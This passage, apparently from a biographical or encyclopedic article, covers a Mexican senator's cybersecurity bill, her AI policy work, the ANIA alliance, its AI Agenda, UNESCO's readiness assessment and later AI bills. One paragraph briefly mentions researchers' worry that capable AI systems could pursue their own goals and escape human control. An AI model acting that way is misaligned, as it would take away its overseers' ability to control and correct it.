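In *Cybersecurity in Mexico*, Llamas Covarrubias (2025) listed 14 legislative proposals on the subject between October 2015 and March 2025. Lagunes's was the twelfth. He noted that she explicitly sought to align Mexican law with international standards, including the Budapest Convention, a treaty that helps countries investigate cybercrime together. Mexico had not joined it, and Lagunes argued that updating criminal law would achieve little without international cooperation.

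The first public criticism was about enforcement. Víctor Ruiz, head of the Mexican security company SILIKN, told Luis Pablo Segundo, writing for the newspaper Plaza de Armas, that the bill stated what should happen without explaining how. He thought the bill was a reasonable draft, but that it was too general to work as a law and would leave legal gaps. He asked, for example, how Mexico would bring a North Korean hacker to trial.

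The North Korean example is a little unfair, because no Mexican law can force another country to hand over a suspect. His broader complaint is more convincing. He pointed out, for instance, that the bill promised coordination with other countries but did not specify what the Mexican government would do.

Civil liberties were another concern. CELE, an Argentina-based research centre on freedom of expression, had examined two earlier bills in *Cybersecurity as a Straitjacket in Mexico's Regulatory Framework*. Javier López Casarín, a Green deputy, filed one of them, withdrew it in March 2024 after strong criticism, and filed a revised version a week later. CELE objected that his original bill would let the armed forces conduct loosely defined operations in cyberspace, let authorities take down websites without clear judicial procedures, and punish content that "misinforms the population".

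Lagunes's bill, which CELE was not writing about, put more emphasis on privacy, free expression and prevention. But it also gave the Defence Ministry a role in protecting cyberspace and, according to her summary, would prohibit spreading false information online. Her party colleague had run into trouble over the same questions of who would decide what was false and what limits would apply to the military. Llamas Covarrubias identifies weak privacy safeguards, unclear oversight and vaguely defined crimes as recurring reasons why cybersecurity bills fail in Mexico.

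The cybersecurity bill also shows signs of haste. Lagunes's account of how it was written repeats much of the account in the neurorights bill, including the figure of more than 50 hours of discussion, and even says that the sessions sought a text reflecting all views on neurorights. The document lists 17 participants, most of whom had not worked on the earlier bill, so separate consultations may well have taken place, but the copied passages make its description of them unreliable.

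By October 2024 a new Congress and a new president, Claudia Sheinbaum of Morena, were in office. Valverde (2024) reported in *Cybersecurity Challenges Amid Political Transition in Mexico* that the bill's future was uncertain. Other senators filed their own cybersecurity bills in December 2024 and March 2025. In September 2025 the Senate's Digital Rights Commission began work on a new national law, according to Mexico Business News' *Mexican Senate Promotes New Cybersecurity Work Agenda* (2025).

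Lagunes continued to press for legislation after leaving office. According to the news site Veras, she believed that Mexico's cybersecurity problems had been studied more than enough and that it was time to act. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* reported that Mexico still had no comprehensive cybersecurity law, although the government's plan for 2025–2030 included sending a bill to Congress.

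## The turn to AI policy, from 2023

### Asking about the 2018 strategy

On 30 May 2023 Lagunes used a non-binding motion, *Proposición con punto de acuerdo* (2023), to request a report on the AI strategy that her old office, the Coordination, had presented five years earlier. The motion called on the Coordination, which now worked for López Obrador, and an interministerial technology commission to provide the report and update the strategy if necessary. She wrote that Mexico had been a pioneer in AI studies and strategies but had not turned them into a policy for the whole of government.

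Lagunes's case on jobs relied on *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), which estimated how far large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, could speed up the tasks in American jobs. Its lead author, Tyna Eloundou, worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Lagunes described it as a University of Pennsylvania study, but only one of its four authors worked there.

The motion says in one place that about 19% of workers could have at least half of their tasks affected, and in another that up to 49% could. Both figures are in the study. The researchers counted a task as "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. Some tasks needed only the model, while others also needed software that developers might build around it. If only the tasks that needed just the model are counted, about 3% of workers had at least half of their tasks exposed. The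 share rises to 19% if tasks that also needed other software get half weight, and to 49% if they get full weight. Lagunes didn't explain the difference, so her motion seems to contradict itself.

These figures are not forecasts of job losses, because people who finish a task faster may keep their jobs. They are also for the United States. Mexico has a larger share of workers in farming and manufacturing, which the study rated as less exposed, so its figures would probably be lower. The motion included no estimate for Mexico.

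Lagunes warned that AI developers might collect personal data without consent, use it for purposes people hadn't agreed to, or store it insecurely. She drew her points about disinformation and bias from a discussion that the Senate's science committee had held on 15 March. Speakers there worried that criminals would use AI to write more convincing phishing emails, that chatbots still got facts wrong, and that skewed information could reinforce particular views on gender or politics.

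The motion is less reliable on Mexican law. It dates the data protection law for private companies to 2020, although its footnote gives the correct year, 2010. It also credits a law on "citizen trust" with creating a national ethics committee for emerging technologies. That law eases inspections for businesses that follow the rules and does not deal with AI.

Whether or not either office replied, Mexico still had no new AI strategy a year later, according to UNESCO's *Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024). Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues (2024) report in *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* that the 2018 document had disappeared from official websites by August 2024, so they had to use a copy they had saved earlier.

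### The National Alliance for Artificial Intelligence

Lagunes had launched ANIA in the Senate on 20 April 2023, less than six weeks before she filed the motion. ANIA's stated aim was to strengthen Mexico's "ecosystem" of people and organisations that develop, use and study AI, and to keep them talking about the technology's effects.

Mexico Business News' *Senate Receives ANIA Report on AI Governance, Proposals* (2025) describes ANIA as a platform that brings together government, universities, companies and civil society, but does not say who funds it or whether it is a registered legal entity. These details matter because ANIA advises on rules for companies that may also take part in its work. Microsoft, for example, helped produce *ANIA Mexico Use Case* (Martínez Pinto and González Zepeda, 2024), a favourable case study of the alliance published by the development bank CAF.

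ANIA cannot make rules or require ministries to do anything. Its influence in 2023 and 2024 came largely from Lagunes, who could book rooms in the Senate, invite officials and file proposals. UNESCO called her the alliance's "promoter".

Lagunes's alliance, ANIA, is easy to confuse with the *Agenda Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (national AI agenda), which has the same initials. A coalition named IA2030MX published the agenda in September 2020, before the alliance existed, and slides from the science ministry, Secihti, call it "ANIA". The agenda grew out of the 2018 strategy and, according to Ricaurte and colleagues, had the support of only one senior official in the economy ministry, along with contributions from the foreign ministry. The government never adopted it.

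### From the forums to a national agenda

In June 2023 ANIA asked UNESCO for technical help in assessing the state of AI in Mexico. Lagunes opened an online seminar on ethics on 19 July. Around the start of August she opened a Senate forum that began work on the assessment. The forum also discussed a model for regulation, according to Vocero's *Analizan en el Senado modelo para regular Inteligencia Artificial* (2023).

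She and ANIA then organised six round tables in the Senate. At the session on innovation and industry, specialists argued that regulation would not hold back innovation, Vocero reported. One of them, Itzul Girón, said that a group of experts was designing a regulatory framework for "autonomous cognitive agents". By December Lagunes was looking to the next government. Vocero's *Proponen en el Senado incluir en PND del próximo gobierno estrategias* (2023) covered a proposal to include AI strategies in that government's National Development Plan, the document in which each new president sets priorities for the term.

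The consultation went beyond these public events. UNESCO counted 18 discussion groups on six themes and more than 250 participants, including legislators, federal and state officials, academics, companies and civil society organisations. The Senate round tables probably overlapped with these groups.

ANIA presented the result, the AI Agenda 2024–2030, in the Senate on 15 May 2024, less than three weeks before the presidential election. The timing was good for offering ideas to a new administration, but it left the outgoing government little reason to act on them.

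Sources disagree about who produced the document. Mexico Business News' *INAI Launches Agenda to Position Mexico as AI Governance Leader* (2024) credited it to INAI, the transparency and data protection institute, whose commissioners had a leading part in presenting it. But Robles Belmont and Sued (2026), in *Imaginarios de la inteligencia artificial en México*, cite Lagunes as first author, followed by Y. Martínez Mancilla and others, with ANIA as publisher. The OECD's policy database entry, *Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, likewise describes it as a joint work by many experts, which ANIA coordinated in collaboration with UNESCO. INAI seems to have been a prominent participant rather than the author.

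The Agenda contains eight public policy recommendations with 56 actions to carry them out, 29 recommendations on regulation, 14 on governance and three on indicators for measuring progress. Its main proposals were to:

- make AI part of the National Development Plan and the government's digital strategy, and map who was already developing and using it in Mexico;
- set principles for the safe development of new technologies, and create regulatory "sandboxes", where companies can test products under supervision and with looser rules;
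- reduce bias and inequality through training and media literacy, and measure the environmental effects of data centres;
- teach AI at every level of education and retrain workers;
- spend more on research, set up centres of excellence, support open-source software, and finance infrastructure with a mix of public and private money.

Robles Belmont and Sued, researchers at Mexico's National Autonomous University, compared the Agenda with two OECD papers. They concluded that it treats AI mainly as something for Mexico to adopt rather than develop. The OECD papers stressed the need for large computing facilities to train AI systems and for the state to take an active role in financing them. The Agenda gave such facilities low priority and described the state's role mostly as attracting private investors. The researchers thought this would make it easier for foreign capital to enter than for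 Mexico to build its own scientific capacity.

The comparison is a little unfair, because one of the OECD papers is about computing capacity and so covers hardware in more detail than a general agenda does. Robles Belmont and Sued also argue that the Agenda emphasizes raising awareness over regulating risky uses, which is hard to reconcile with its 29 recommendations on regulation. Their point about investment is stronger, because a country that rents nearly all its computing power from foreign companies has limited control over the price or terms of use. The Agenda's call for "technological sovereignty" needed a plan to address that.

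### What UNESCO found

UNESCO published its readiness assessment on 3 July 2024, seven weeks after ANIA presented the Agenda. The assessment examines a country's laws, society, science and education, economy and technical infrastructure to see how prepared it is to govern AI ethically. Centro-i, a Mexican organisation led by the consultant Elena Estavillo, applied the method. ANIA had requested the study and helped carry it out.

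The assessment's main criticism was that Mexico had lost the lead it had in 2018. It cited the Latin American AI Index for 2023, which gave Mexico 2.78 points out of 100 for vision and institutions, against a regional average of 33.68. For strategy, Mexico scored 8.33 and the regional average was 35.41. UNESCO also said that Mexico had no national digital strategy, but López Obrador's government had published one for 2021–2024, although it was not an AI strategy.

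Mexico did much better on privacy and access to information. It ranked second of 138 countries for its legal right to information, though UNESCO noted that open government had yet to become a reality. The assessment largely credited INAI for the legal framework, but INAI was abolished five months later, which put this part of the assessment out of date.

The results on education and research were mixed. Only 29% of primary schools had internet access for teaching, according to 2021 figures, and women made up 32% of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2023. But Mexico and Brazil together held 95% of Latin America's AI patents, according to UNESCO's press release (2024).

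UNESCO recommended mapping the country's AI activity, creating a legal framework, designing the institutions to govern AI and then issuing a national strategy. These recommendations closely resemble the Agenda. UNESCO says that its assessment method also guided the Agenda, so the two documents can't be treated as independent expert opinions.

### Her views on AI

Lagunes wanted regulation to rest on ethics, human rights and innovation. According to Vocero, she took ethics to include responsibility for how people develop and use AI, data integrity, and transparency about how algorithms work. She also said ethics should be part of all AI laws and policies rather than a separate chapter.

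These principles are broad enough for almost anyone to support. Her views on timing were more specific, but they are hard to reconcile. At a forum in the lower chamber, probably in October 2023, she said that Mexico would have to guarantee universal connectivity, digital and financial inclusion, and education before regulating AI, according to the Cámara de Diputados. Taken literally, this would have postponed any law for years, since 22% of Mexicans aged six or over did not use the internet in 2022. Yet in September she had proposed giving Congress the power to legislate on AI, and in November she called for urgent action in several high-risk areas. She may have meant that a law would achieve little without better access and education, which is more reasonable.

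Vocero's *Plantean en el Senado atender impacto de inteligencia artificial en campañas políticas* (2023) reported that the high-risk areas were the environment, work and political campaigns. That month a digital rights committee also called for a working group to examine the use of AI in the 2024 elections, according to Mexico Business News. Lagunes knew the subject first-hand, having run digital strategy for a presidential candidate in a race with a lot of artificial support on Twitter.

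At the July 2023 seminar on ethics, Lagunes said that machines could already assess human intelligence and asked what decisions they would make in the near future if they were going to think like people, Vocero reported. Her question touches on a worry among some AI researchers that highly capable systems could pursue their own goals and escape human control, possibly with catastrophic results. But she raised it as an ethical question and did not propose a safeguard. Her May 2023 motion doesn't mention loss of control or catastrophe, and neither was among the high-risk areas she named in November, so this one remark is too little to treat as a position on catastrophic risk.

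### The case for a "sovereign" policy

In August 2024, Ricaurte and eight other Mexican specialists published a rival proposal calling for a "sovereign" AI policy, which they defined as one based on the interests of Mexican society and free from foreign interference. Some of them had represented Mexico in the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, and others belonged to a feminist AI research network. The group said it had no party affiliation and had received no funding for the paper.

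Ricaurte and colleagues agreed with ANIA on much, including the need for a national strategy, better training and more research. They disagreed most over infrastructure. Ricaurte and colleagues wanted Mexico to invest in public data centres and computing capacity and to build up its own industry over the long term, whereas the Agenda relied much more on private capital. Public investment would give Mexico more control, but it is expensive, and the equipment ages quickly. Private investment is cheaper for the state but leaves it more dependent on a few companies. A mixed approach could work if the government first decided which systems it must control itself, such as those holding health or police data.

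They also placed more emphasis on enforceable rights. Their recommendations included limits on AI in policing and the military, penalties for privacy violations, compensation for people harmed by AI systems, and protection for workers in the digital economy. They argued that a strategy should name the institutions responsible and come with a budget.

They also objected that the people most likely to suffer from badly designed systems, such as Indigenous communities, migrants and people with disabilities, had not had a meaningful say in Mexico's AI proposals so far. ANIA had an open call and 250 participants, but involving many experts and organisations does not guarantee that these groups took part or that anyone acted on their advice. The same criticism applies to the sovereign policy paper, which nine experts wrote, though they offered it as a starting point for a broader process.

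### After the Senate

ANIA, which Lagunes founded, continued after she left the Senate. In April 2025 the alliance presented its case study to the Senate commission on AI. Cristina Martínez Pinto, who co-wrote the study and headed the consultancy PIT Policy Lab, explained possible next steps. By then ANIA had trained more than 3,000 people through its AcademIA programme, aimed particularly at teachers, women and small businesses. It had also formed technical groups on regulatory sandboxes and on neurorights and cybersecurity, the subjects of Lagunes's last two large bills.

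The case study listed the federal government's low participation and the disruption that follows a change of administration among ANIA's difficulties, and recommended making the alliance a permanent advisory body. This would make the alliance more secure, but any law creating such a body should also require it to disclose its funding and its members' interests.

Lagunes's most recent clearly documented role was in May 2025, when she spoke for ANIA at the M360 Series conference in a session on AI, investment and connectivity. It is unclear whether she still led or worked for the alliance in December 2026.

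### Bills and government plans, 2025–2026

Congress has had no shortage of AI proposals. Ricaurte and colleagues counted 43 in the two chambers by August 2024, and more followed:

- On 30 April 2025 the lower chamber's gazette, Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025), carried a bill for a federal law on ethical, sovereign and inclusive AI.
- On 3 December 2025 Juanita Guerra Mena, a Green senator, proposed a general law on the use and control of AI in the public and private sectors. She had also taken part in the April session where ANIA presented its case study.
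- On 11 February 2026 Ruiz (2026), a Morena senator, proposed a National AI Law. She argued that Mexico would fall behind countries that were already legislating and investing, and that fear of risks should not paralyse innovation.

These proposals overlap with the Agenda's call for a legal framework, but the whole Agenda could not be carried out through an AI law alone. Changes to school curricula, retraining for workers and funding for research centres depend mainly on ministries and the annual budget. The bills also differ in emphasis. The title of Guerra Mena's bill stresses control, while Ruiz's argument is largely about competitiveness.

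The constitution also poses a difficulty, because powers it does not expressly give to the federal authorities belong to the states. In a proposal published by the Senado de la República, legislators argued that Congress should first obtain an express power to regulate AI, to remove any doubt. Lagunes's 2023 amendment would have granted that power. Congress can already legislate on related matters such as commerce and telecommunications, but a law covering every use of AI, including by state governments, would be easier to challenge without such an amendment.

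On 21 April 2026 Congress was still discussing how to write an AI law. In *Con punto de acuerdo, para exhortar a la Junta de Coordinación Política*, Aguilar Gil (2026) asked the lower chamber's leadership to create a special commission to design a framework for one. Her motion was non-binding, and it is unclear whether Congress acted on it before December 2026.

Sheinbaum's government has put more emphasis on computing. At a forum on 11 June 2025, Secihti (2025) presented a national network for AI and high-performance computing. This is closer to the recommendations in the OECD papers and the sovereign policy paper than to those in the Agenda. The new Agency for Digital Transformation and Telecommunications, which handles much of the work that Lagunes's office once coordinated, helped organise the forum. Eruviel Ávila, who by then chaired the lower chamber's science committee, was one of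 the opening speakers. Lagunes had worked on his 2011 campaign for governor.

In its slides from that month, the ministry cited UNESCO's assessment and acknowledged that Mexico still had no national AI strategy. The government thus accepted a problem that ANIA had helped to identify, but as of June 2025 it had not adopted the Agenda as its response.
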